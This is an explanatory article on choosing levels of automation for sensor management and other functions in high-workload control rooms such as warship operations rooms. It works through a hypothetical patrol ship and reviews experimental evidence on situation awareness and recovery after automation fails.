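# Levels of automation and manual sensor management in high-workload human-machine systems

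## What operators, automation and sensors do in a busy control room

In a control room, a few operators run a large technical process from screens and consoles. Computers and sensors do most of the moment-to-moment work, often faster than a person could follow. The operators set the goals, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong. A function's level of automation is the share of it that the machine does without the operator, from none to all. Designers have to pick this level separately for each function. Sensor management, which they have often left to people, means deciding which sensor to use, where and when to point it, for what purpose and with which settings.

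A warship's operations room has all these parts in one compartment.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

The US Navy calls its operations room the combat information center. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there under a tactical action officer. Some watch for aircraft and missiles while others follow ships, look out for submarines or match electronic signals to objects. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that the sailors typically wear headsets with a different voice circuit in each ear.

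The team uses a combat management system, software that gathers sensor data and supports the team's decisions. De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes the work on each object as a sequence. After sensors detect something, the system combines their readings over time and determines which of them belong to the same object, a step called correlation. This produces a track, the system's record of one outside object, with its estimated position, type and identity. All the tracks together form the operational picture, which operators use to make decisions.

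Classification then determines the type of object, such as an airliner or a patrol boat. Identification determines whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. In threat assessment, the team judges how much danger the track poses to the ship or to others nearby. A hostile track may pose no direct danger. Engagement covers both deciding to use force and using it.

New tracks are labeled "pending" until an operator has had time to look at them. "Unknown" means there is too little information to identify the object. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that a screen full of pending tracks indicates a lack of time, while one full of unknown tracks indicates a lack of data. This difference matters for design because extra help will clear pending tracks, but unknown ones may have to wait for better sensor data.

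Someone has to keep monitoring every track after it is labelled, because identity rests partly on behaviour that can change, such as height, speed, manoeuvres and whether an aircraft keeps to its air lane. A former destroyer commander gave Ziezulewicz an example. An unknown track at 10,000 feet, heading towards the aircraft carrier at 340 knots, is probably a friendly F-18, and other systems on the ship would soon confirm it. In the Red Sea, a hostile drone might appear at the same bearing and range but lower, and operators or radar systems sometimes swap the two tracks, so the crew selects the track and checks it repeatedly. The same officer described false radar returns that look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He warned that crews who routinely delete such clutter could one day delete the track of a real missile.

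### Where the sensors point

Each of these steps depends on what the sensors have observed, and a sensor cannot observe everything at once. *Automatic Sensor Management* (van Valkenburg-van Haarst, van Norden and Bolderheij, 2008) draws on interviews with operational experts to explain what a naval ship's sensors are for. The experts wanted the operational picture to be complete and accurate. It is complete if every relevant object has a track, preferably only one, and accurate if there is little uncertainty about each object's position, type and identity. Sensors have to search empty sky and sea to make the picture complete, and return to objects the crew already knows about to make it accurate.

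*Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) treats each time slot as a fixed budget, T₀, which the radar divides between scanning for new targets and tracking known ones. More time on a known target makes its track more accurate, while more time on scanning reduces the number of targets the radar misses. The model gives each tracked target a priority weight and uses a coefficient, β, to weigh missed targets against tracking accuracy. β expresses how much accuracy the user would give up to miss fewer targets, which depends on the mission rather than on the physics of the radar.

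A camera has a narrower view. The operator points it at an object, compares the silhouette with pictures of the types the crew expects to meet, and looks for matching distinctive features. If nothing matches and the object seems relevant, the crew tries other sensors or moves the ship closer. While the camera is zoomed in on one boat, it provides no information about others.

In 2008, according to van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues, operators managed sensors by hand. They translated the mission's needs into technical settings, within the rules on the use of force and the plans that limit when the ship may transmit. They had to know what each setting did and how the sensors made up for one another's weaknesses. Software can take over sensor allocation, the part of sensor management that assigns observation tasks to particular sensors, but someone must still define what counts as important.

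### One operator, one radar, one camera

In a hypothetical example, a small patrol ship has one operator, one radar and one camera. The radar spends 2 per cent of its time on each track it keeps up to date and the rest searching. The camera needs 20 seconds per track to turn, focus and give the operator a usable silhouette. Over an afternoon, the number of tracks within 38 nautical miles rises from 9 to 34.

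| | Quiet | Normal | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks within 38 nautical miles | 9 | 19 | 34 |
| Tracks that behave as if hostile | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Radar time left for searching | 82% | 62% | 32% |
| Time for the camera to visit every track once | 3 min | 6 min 20 s | 11 min 20 s |

An aircraft flying straight at the ship at 340 knots covers 38 nautical miles in about 6 minutes 40 seconds. With 19 tracks, an operator who works down the list will get the camera onto the aircraft just before it arrives. With 34 tracks, the aircraft can reach the ship before the operator gets to it. Somewhere between 19 and 34 tracks, taking them in order stops being safe and the operator has to choose which ones to neglect. The radar also has less than half its earlier search time left to find anything new.

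The timings are made up, but the track counts come from an experiment in which de Greef and Arciszewski had 18 university students work at a simplified naval workstation. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the number of tracks and the share of suspicious ones increased together, the experiment cannot show how much of the increase in workload was due to the number of tracks alone.

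### Why demand rises and falls so sharply

Workload here means the demands of the task relative to what the operator can handle at that moment. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Human Mental Workload* and found no universally accepted definition, but this one suits a control room because both the demands and the operator's capacity change. Training raises capacity over months and fatigue lowers it over a watch, so an operator who is comfortable with 19 tracks may find the same number too many six hours later.

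Demand can change much faster than that. According to the U.S. Navy, 19 October 2023 was a routine day for the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea until around four in the afternoon, when the situation changed abruptly. In a 10-hour engagement whose timing the attacker chose, the ship shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles. In such an attack, operators must take each new arrival through the whole sequence, starting with correlation, and check the ambiguous ones a second and third time. Ships must also agree with one another about what each track is, which adds talk when people have least time for it. Identifying a couple of aircraft this way is hard, the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz, and with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones it is "very, very hard".

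Even highly motivated people find it difficult to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) note in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence. An operator whose attention has lapsed must then catch up with the situation while it is getting worse. In *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem among six dispatchers at a German energy company. The dispatchers' ordinary hours were monotonous, and they found the sudden switch from calm to high pressure especially exhausting. The sample is small, but finding the pattern outside combat suggests that it has more to do with the type of work than with combat.

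Other workplaces share this structure. In a drone control station, an operator responsible for several aircraft has little to do while they cruise but a lot when they approach a target. On a missile-test range, staff follow a vehicle with radars and cameras and may have only seconds to decide whether to destroy it if it strays. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan recount in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that during the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, hundreds of alarms within a very short period overwhelmed the plant's operators, who held on to wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit. They also cite air traffic control studies in which people gave only high-level instructions to aircraft that otherwise flew themselves, and performance still declined significantly beyond 16 aircraft.

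### The supervisor's job

This kind of work is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and steps in when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea from a problem in space flight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it directly. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the ground and the craft's own computers. Operators in a control room also act through a computer, though over a short distance.

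Hawley and colleagues list five functions that Sheridan found humans still perform in many such systems. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when conditions become abnormal, and learns from what happened. On the invented patrol ship, the operator might plan by deciding before the watch that fast, low tracks get the camera first, and intervene by moving the camera off a fishing boat that the software had picked. Both tasks are quite different from steering a radar dish by hand, and Hawley and colleagues conclude that system design, selection and training all have to reflect the difference.

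To do any of this well, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Situation awareness is the operator's own knowledge, whereas the operational picture is data in a computer, and either can be good while the other is poor. For example, all 34 tracks may be labelled correctly when the operator has taken in only ten of them. Or the operator may have heard over the radio that a track is a friendly helicopter while the display still shows it as unknown.

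Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and monitoring work, and adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In sensor management, the bias can also stop operators from collecting the evidence that would expose a mistake. If the software wrongly labels a track neutral and the operator accepts the label, the operator has no reason to point a camera at the track for 20 seconds to check.

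### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the supervisor as a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, a title modelled on "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that people now use the phrase as a safety claim without saying what the human does. They trace much of the problem to confusion between two meanings of "loop".

In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is kept informed but not normally expected to act. In engineering, a control loop carries readings from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machinery, so a person in the loop can change what happens. A vendor who has provided only a screen can truthfully say the operator is in the loop in the everyday sense, and let the buyer assume the operator has control.

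The loop metaphor fits an operations room, because an order to turn the camera goes out to a machine and new readings come back. Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether, because decisions there do not routinely flow back to the sources of the data. Their practical questions still apply in an operations room: what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect.

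Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, worked with a group from Europe, North America and Japan to define when a car driver is in, on or out of the loop. A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop monitors without physically controlling the car. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these as points on a continuum, and by monitoring they mean understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at it. By these definitions, an operator on the patrol ship who points the camera and follows what it shows is in the loop. If the software points the camera and the operator keeps following, the operator is on the loop. An operator who has stopped following is out of the loop, whether the operator or the software is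 pointing the camera.

Wilson and colleagues report that writers on military and aviation systems usually use "on the loop" differently, to mean that a human could intervene but does not have to. This definition concerns authority, whereas the driving definition concerns attention, and an operator can have either without the other. For example, an operator may closely follow an engagement on a display that has no stop button, or may hold a veto but not have looked at the screen for ten minutes. Policy documents add to the confusion. *Let Me Take Over* recounts that the European Commission's expert group on AI lists "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" as mechanisms for human oversight, so a label for a person's position relative to the system can be mistaken for evidence that the person is in charge.

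An operator who has both attention and authority may still have too little time to exercise control. In *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (Military Times, 2024), the ship's commander said that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. On the invented patrol ship, that would leave time for at most one look through the camera.

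## Choosing a level of automation for each function

The patrol ship's designers have to decide, well before the ship enters service, whether the operator controls the camera or it moves automatically. They need finer categories than "manual" and "automatic", because software can also list the options, recommend one, or act unless somebody objects.

### Ten levels between manual and automatic

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank proposed intermediate levels to counter the common assumption at the time that a system was either automated or not. He adds that they never meant the scale as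 guidance for design.

Most people now know the scale from a shortened list that appeared in 2000. Applied to the patrol ship's camera, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | The patrol ship's camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks a track and turns the camera by hand |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists all 34 tracks |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the three most suspicious tracks |
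| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends one track, and the operator turns the camera |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the operator approves | The camera turns when the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The camera turns after five seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The camera turns, and a message gives the new track |
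| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The camera turns, and the operator can open a log |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the operator | The camera turns, and the software reports only some of its moves |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The camera turns, and the operator has no say |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the last moment the operator can stop the action. If the operator is too busy on the radio to respond, a camera at level 5 stays where it is, while one at level 6 moves.

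The scale mainly describes who has the authority to make the final decision, as Cummings (2014) points out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* From level 7 upwards, though, the computer already has that authority, and the levels differ only in what it tells the operator. The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them, so going from 5 to 6 can matter far more than going from 8 to 9, and an average of several levels is meaningless.

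### A separate level for each stage

The shortened list appeared in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which also changed how designers use the list. The paper divides a system's functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can have a different level of automation in each.

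Suppose that on one ship the software finds and identifies every track, while the crew makes and carries out all decisions about force. On another, the crew identifies tracks by hand, but a gun fires automatically at anything they label hostile. Somebody could describe both ships as half automated, but only on the first can a person catch a wrong label before it does any harm. If a tired operator on the second ship mislabels a track as hostile, the gun fires at it without further review.

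The stages take some care to apply, because a function that belongs to one stage can contain all four on a smaller scale. Pointing the camera acquires information for the ship, so it belongs in the first stage, but the pointing software has to read the list of tracks, rank them, pick one and turn the camera. A designer can automate the turning and leave the picking to the operator. The ten levels also fit some stages badly. In identification, for instance, "acting" means entering a label, so levels 4 and 5 differ by little more than a keystroke.

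### From the model to a procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their primary test of a proposed level is its effect on the people who work with it. This covers workload, situation awareness, complacency (an operator no longer checks a machine that is usually right) and the loss of skills through lack of practice. Secondary tests include the automation's reliability and the cost of a wrong decision or action. A designer can work through the model in six steps:

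1. List the functions, each narrow enough that a person or a program could take it over alone. "Sensor management" is too broad, while "choose the camera's next track" is about right.
2. Place each function in one of the four stages.
3. Propose a level for it.
4. Work out what that level would do to the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills.
5. Ask how often the automation will be wrong, and what a wrong action would cost.
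6. Change the level or split the function wherever a test fails, and go through the tests again.

The oldest aid for the third step is a 1951 list by Paul Fitts and colleagues of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (repetitive work, fast responses). In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that machines now match or beat people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. They instead begin by asking whether safety requires full automation of the function and whether full automation is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so most functions end up shared between people and machines.

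Cummings suggests looking at uncertainty, because the more uncertain the situation, the stronger the argument for keeping a person in the decision. Keeping a camera steady on a moving boat is a skill with constant feedback, which computers handle well if their sensors are reliable. Ranking tracks by speed and height means following rules, which computers also do well unless something matters that the designers did not include. Working out what an unfamiliar boat intends to do takes knowledge and often experience of unusual cases. Some of the article's examples of what computer vision could not do in 2014 are out of date, but a designer can still ask how much uncertainty remains with today's sensors.

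A design can fail the fourth step by giving the operator too little work as well as too much. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, warns against automation that removes work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones. Under the same standard, designers may automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing the operator's involvement, situation awareness or performance. This rule is more useful if designers read it as a requirement to name the meaningful work the operator will still have. Read literally, it would forbid most automation, because automating a task nearly always reduces someone's involvement in it.

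Designers cannot calculate a level of automation from the six steps. Dickerson and colleagues found that many of the methods published since 1983 for dividing work between people and machines are qualitative and descriptive. Two competent designers could follow the six steps and choose different levels, so trials are important. The FAA standard requires trials before a system enters service, in a realistic setting, with representative users, and with the automation both working and failing.

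### The patrol ship, function by function

Level 7 suits the radar's search pattern better than level 10. No operator could direct a radar beam by hand many times a second, and the rules for doing it are well understood, so a high level of automation makes sense. Level 10 would keep workload low, but it would not give the operator enough situation awareness. As the number of tracks grows, the radar has less time left for searching, and an operator who does not know this may assume that an area of sea is empty because the screen shows nothing there. At level 7, the radar still manages its own time but always shows the operator how much of it is spent searching.

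How far searching may fall depends on the mission. Suppose the designer sets a minimum of 40 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for tracking, enough for 30 tracks at 2 per cent each. With 34 tracks, the radar has to save 8 percentage points, which it could do by updating eight of the tracks half as often. Choosing which eight requires a judgement about what matters, so the designer treats this as a separate decision and assigns it to level 5, where the radar proposes eight tracks and the operator approves or changes the selection.

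If the operator takes 8 seconds to choose each track and 10 seconds to judge each silhouette at level 1, the camera's three looks a minute take up 54 seconds of every minute. At level 5, if approving each suggested track takes 2 seconds, the total drops to 36 seconds. Level 6, which lets the software act without an answer, would save at most another 6 seconds, so most of the saving comes from having the software suggest the track.

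The remaining tests favor different levels. Approving each move keeps the operator aware of where the camera is pointed and lets the operator use knowledge that the software lacks, such as an odd radio call from one of the boats. But a wrong look wastes only 20 seconds, in which an aircraft at 340 knots covers about 1.9 nautical miles, and a level 5 camera stands idle whenever the operator is too busy to answer. Level 5 is the better choice by a narrow margin. If trials showed the camera standing idle for much of a busy hour, the designer would have good reason to move it to level 6. At either level, the operator should sometimes point the camera unaided to stay in practice.

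Identification is safer at level 4, where the software suggests a label and shows its evidence, and the track stays pending until the operator enters a label. At level 7, the software would label every track and report what it had done, which would eliminate the queue of pending tracks. But if it got 98 per cent of labels right, there would be 0.68 wrong labels on average in every 34 tracks, probably among the ambiguous ones, where mistakes are most dangerous. An operator who has just seen 49 correct labels also has little reason to check the fiftieth. The same error rate would hardly matter in camera pointing, where a mistake wastes 20 seconds, but a wrong label could leave a threat unwatched or get a civilian killed. The drawback of level 4 is a longer queue on a busy afternoon.

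Response covers both choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 5, the software recommends and prepares an action, then waits for the operator's approval. This suits decisions to use force because nobody can take back a shot. Level 5 fails if approval cannot come in time, which may happen with the anti-ship ballistic missiles that the USS Carney faced. A ship that expects such missiles needs either a higher level for that one threat or another way to survive it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts defensive weapons in the same class as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before a person could intervene. Because failure does so much harm, Shneiderman wants extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring during use.

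| Function | Stage | First proposal | After testing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar's search pattern | Acquiring information | 10 | 7 | Too fast for manual control, but the operator must see how much searching still goes on |
| Camera pointing | Acquiring information | 1 | 5 | Suggestions save most of the time, and approval brings in the operator's knowledge |
| Identification | Analysing information | 7 | 4 | Errors are rare, hard to notice and possibly fatal |
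| Response | Choosing and carrying out an action | 5 | 5, unless approval would come too late | Nobody can undo the use of force |

These levels depend on the mission as much as on the equipment. If the same ship were counting fishing boats, a wrong label would mean a wasted trip, so identification could reasonably go back to level 7.

### What a single number leaves out

Two cameras at level 5, where the software waits for the operator's approval, can be very different to work with. One shows a track number and an "approve" button, so the operator can do little except agree or refuse. The other shows why the software picked the track and which suspicious tracks the camera has not visited lately, and if the operator rejects a fishing boat, the software stops suggesting that boat. This lets the operator and the software correct each other's mistakes.

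Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues base their criticism of the scale on differences like these. They argue that a level describes how independent the machine is of the person, but that how well the two work together depends on how each relies on the other. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises their alternative, "co-active design", in which designers analyse this interdependence to decide what they should automate. For the camera, designers would ask what the operator must know to judge a suggestion and what the software must learn from the operator to make a better one, neither of which is specified by a level from 1 to 10.

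Shneiderman replaces the single line from manual control to full automation with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, because on a single line every step towards automation looks like a loss of control. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for a high position on both axes. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. On the patrol ship, the operator might draw a sector on the screen, set the camera to inspect every fast track inside it, and interrupt at any time. The camera would then do more by itself than a hand-steered one, and the operator would have more influence over what the ship observes.

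Shneiderman's framework also covers excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the airflow. The manual did not describe the system, and pilots were not trained to override it. At the other extreme, full manual control would let pilots make a fatal mistake with reverse thrust, so an interlock stops them from engaging it until the landing gear detects the plane's weight on the ground.

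Practitioners have also had trouble applying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, recount that several airlines wrote policies around rigid levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations do not fit a single ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the idea of levels asked whether anyone found it useful, and nobody did.

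The airlines' experience is evidence against using a single level for a whole aircraft, but much weaker evidence against setting a separate level for each function, as the 2000 model recommends. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that with enough separate scales, researchers end up describing each system individually and lose the general predictions that were supposed to make levels useful. They also doubt that levels predict how skilled operators perform in complex work. But the designer of one patrol ship needs a precise description of one system and may not need a general theory.

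The best defence of levels is therefore modest. Cummings argued in 2014 that the scale, though imperfect, helps engineers picture their options and gives them terms for debating them. By 2018, according to Kaber, Cummings saw no use for it in design beyond classifying systems. Classification is still useful when it settles who may act without whose approval. For example, a navy can specify in a contract that software may prepare a weapon but may not fire it without approval, and a tester can check whether the system follows that rule. A requirement for "high human control" is harder to test because Shneiderman's axes run from low to high with no marks in between.

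A level of automation does not identify who is responsible for the outcome, however. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists this among the criticisms of levels from a 2018 paper by Kaber. If an operator has four seconds to think and approves a bad recommendation, level 5 identifies who approved it, but not whether the fault lay with the operator, the programmer or whoever allowed only four seconds.

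Designers can use the two approaches one after the other. Kaber recommends using levels early, while designers are still working out which divisions of work are feasible, and co-active design later, for detailed design and prototype tests. On the patrol ship, the designer would first put the camera at level 5, then specify what the screen must show so that two seconds is enough for a sensible approval.

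### Three ways to run an uncrewed vessel

In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, tried out separate levels of automation for fleets of uncrewed naval boats that a person supervises remotely. They wanted team design patterns, which are reusable templates that set out who does what when people and automation work together.

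The team started from an eight-level NASA scale for spacecraft, which applies levels to the steps of a decision cycle familiar to military staff (observe, orient, decide, act). These steps correspond closely to the four stages of the 2000 model. Because a level's meaning can be unclear from its number alone, the team named each one. Level 4 became "task delegation", in which the automation proposes and ranks tasks and the human selects one. Level 6 became "goal delegation", in which the human sets goals and the automation generates tasks, starts the best one and reports it, so the human can intervene only after the task has begun.

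One of the first two patterns used level 4 throughout, and the other used level 6. The researchers built an interface for each and took two experts in naval operations through a scenario with three steps, from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts had no clear overall favourite, and saw strengths in each level in different situations. The team then combined the two levels in a third pattern, built a new interface, and had two other experts evaluate it in a similar way.

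In the mixed pattern, the automation gathers and filters sensor data and makes a first interpretation, both at level 6. The operator can call up the unfiltered data and see the reasons for each label. For decisions, the automation works at level 4, ranking proposals that the operator can overrule with an action of their own. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, but seeks approval for anything critical to safety or likely to escalate a confrontation. Before a mission, the crew can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission.

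According to van Tuijn and colleagues, the experts preferred different levels of automation for different steps of the decision, depending on the situation, and this mix best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities. One operator cannot read the raw sensor data from several boats, so the early steps need a lot of automation, but an action that might start a fight needs a person who understands the context.

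This evidence is thin, though, because it consists of the opinions of four experts, two of whom evaluated the mixed pattern and the other two the uniform ones. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet fully evaluated their claims for the mixed pattern. They also list its likely weaknesses: operators may lose track of whether they or the automation are in control, and may come to rely too much on automation that does so much of the early work. The study supports mixed levels as a sensible first proposal for a similar system, but it does not show that crews perform better with them.

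The way the system handles an operator who doesn't respond is a more serious problem. The researchers call the cautious mode "human-approved execution" and class level 4 as keeping the human in the loop. Yet in their detailed design, the system acts either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. If the operator is looking elsewhere, a safety-critical action can go ahead without approval. This is level 6, management by exception, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A navy that asks for "level 4" could therefore get either a weapon that waits for approval or one that fires without it, unless the contract also states what happens when the operator does not respond.

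## What experiments show about higher levels of automation

The experts who tried the Dutch interfaces could say which level they preferred, but not whether crews would perform better with it. Researchers test this by having people do the same task at several levels of automation and comparing the results. The most useful experiments measure performance both while the automation works and after it has failed. On the patrol ship, for example, the camera software might freeze on a busy afternoon, leaving an operator who has not chosen a track for hours with 34 to choose from.

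### Taking over when the automation fails

People who supervise an automated system often struggle when they have to take over manually, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules, helped participants decide or decided for them. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

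Complacency and lost skills may contribute to the problem, and automation can also remove feedback that the manual task provided. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness in their experiment was the shift from active to passive processing of information. An operator who chooses the camera's next track has to compare the candidates, while one who watches the software choose can follow every move without comparing them and may not know which track should come next.

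### Eighteen experiments combined

The measured strength of this effect varies between experiments, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They searched for studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within one of the four stages, or if it automated later stages or more stages.

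Few of the studies reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked each study's conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by result, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). Suppose a study compares three levels, and the highest does significantly better than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. Two of the three pairs agree and one is tied, which gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. The team then averaged the taus across studies.

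| As automation increases | Studies | Average tau | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no effect, 1 better |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

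More automation helps until it fails, and then it does more harm than less automation would. The team called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

The four results vary in how well they are supported. The gain in routine performance is clear, but the loss of situation awareness only just reaches statistical significance. The evidence for reduced workload is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.056 suggests, because the test statistic (−1.28) falls short of the team's own threshold (−1.36). Some studies also found opposite effects. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation was associated with better awareness and a heavier workload, and it made almost no difference to recovery after a failure. The scoring records whether a difference was significant but not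 how large it was, so a tau of −0.34 does not show whether operators will take two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point where the losses become much worse, using six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses actions. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They argued that people who choose actions themselves maintain the awareness they need to take over later. They therefore recommended that, where recovery matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

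This recommendation is plausible, but the −0.90 is based on only two of the six studies, the ones that measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on a targeting task, provides some indirect support. When a computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept control of weapon release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. They also tracked better than they did with no automation. However, a faster response during monitoring does not show that pilots would recover well from a failure.

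Endsley and Kiris suggested that intermediate levels of automation might offer the best compromise. The meta-analysis gives little support for that as a general rule, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk along with its benefits, even at low levels.

### One operator and four drones

An experiment at MIT shows how much design details can matter. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had real experience with military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes of plan and the other with 13. They had to keep the drones on schedule, steer them around threats and avoid bombing targets that headquarters had removed from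 the list.

Three people worked at each of four levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Listed each drone's targets and deadlines in a table |
| 2 | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline |
| 4 | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested which deadlines to postpone |
| 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within up to 30 seconds |

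Scores on the quieter mission did not differ significantly between levels. On the busier one, participants at level 6 did significantly better than those at level 4, who did worst. The researchers had expected suggestions to help. Participants at level 4 saw so many future problems marked on the timeline that they tried to repair the whole schedule at once, and kept requesting delays while drones elsewhere needed their attention. Participants with the plain table dealt with the next deadline and did reasonably well.

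The level 4 software gave advice about the schedule, while the level 6 software took over firing. Because the two versions differed in the function they automated as well as in level, the results do not show that level 6 is better than level 4. A level 4 design with fewer warnings might have done much better, and Mitchell and colleagues say this result may be specific to their software.

The experiment is also relevant to automation bias, because the level 6 software could bomb a forbidden target unless the operator stepped in. Participants bombed eight forbidden targets in all, seven of them on the busier mission. According to the report's summary, participants performed best on several measures with level 6 but also bombed more forbidden targets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that level 6 users had become complacent and left firing to the computer.

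However, the statistical test found no difference between levels (p = 0.88), and the most wrongful strikes happened at level 1, where no automation chose when to fire. With three people per level, one careless participant could change the order. Overload explains the errors at least as well as misplaced trust does. Participants at level 6 also correctly cancelled 13 arming or firing actions. They used the veto button for only five of these and took the longer route of removing the target from the drone's plan for the other eight, so a count of vetoes would miss most of their correct interventions.

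Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones sat waiting for human attention. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed something caused 63 per cent of the waiting on the quieter mission and 72 per cent on the busier one. The researchers conclude that more automation can shorten the time people spend giving commands, but that the need to stay aware of events will still limit how many drones one person can supervise. The link they report between awareness and performance is partly circular, because the observer-based ratings of awareness counted missed targets and idle drones, which also lowered the performance score. They had dropped their direct test of awareness, a set of questions asked during the mission, because its results disagreed with those ratings.

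### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels predict how skilled operators perform, point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The pattern largely disappears across these four studies. But only one of them measured how people took over after a failure. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no effect, which is not enough evidence to show that professionals are unaffected.

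*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and the crews' handling of faults did not change.

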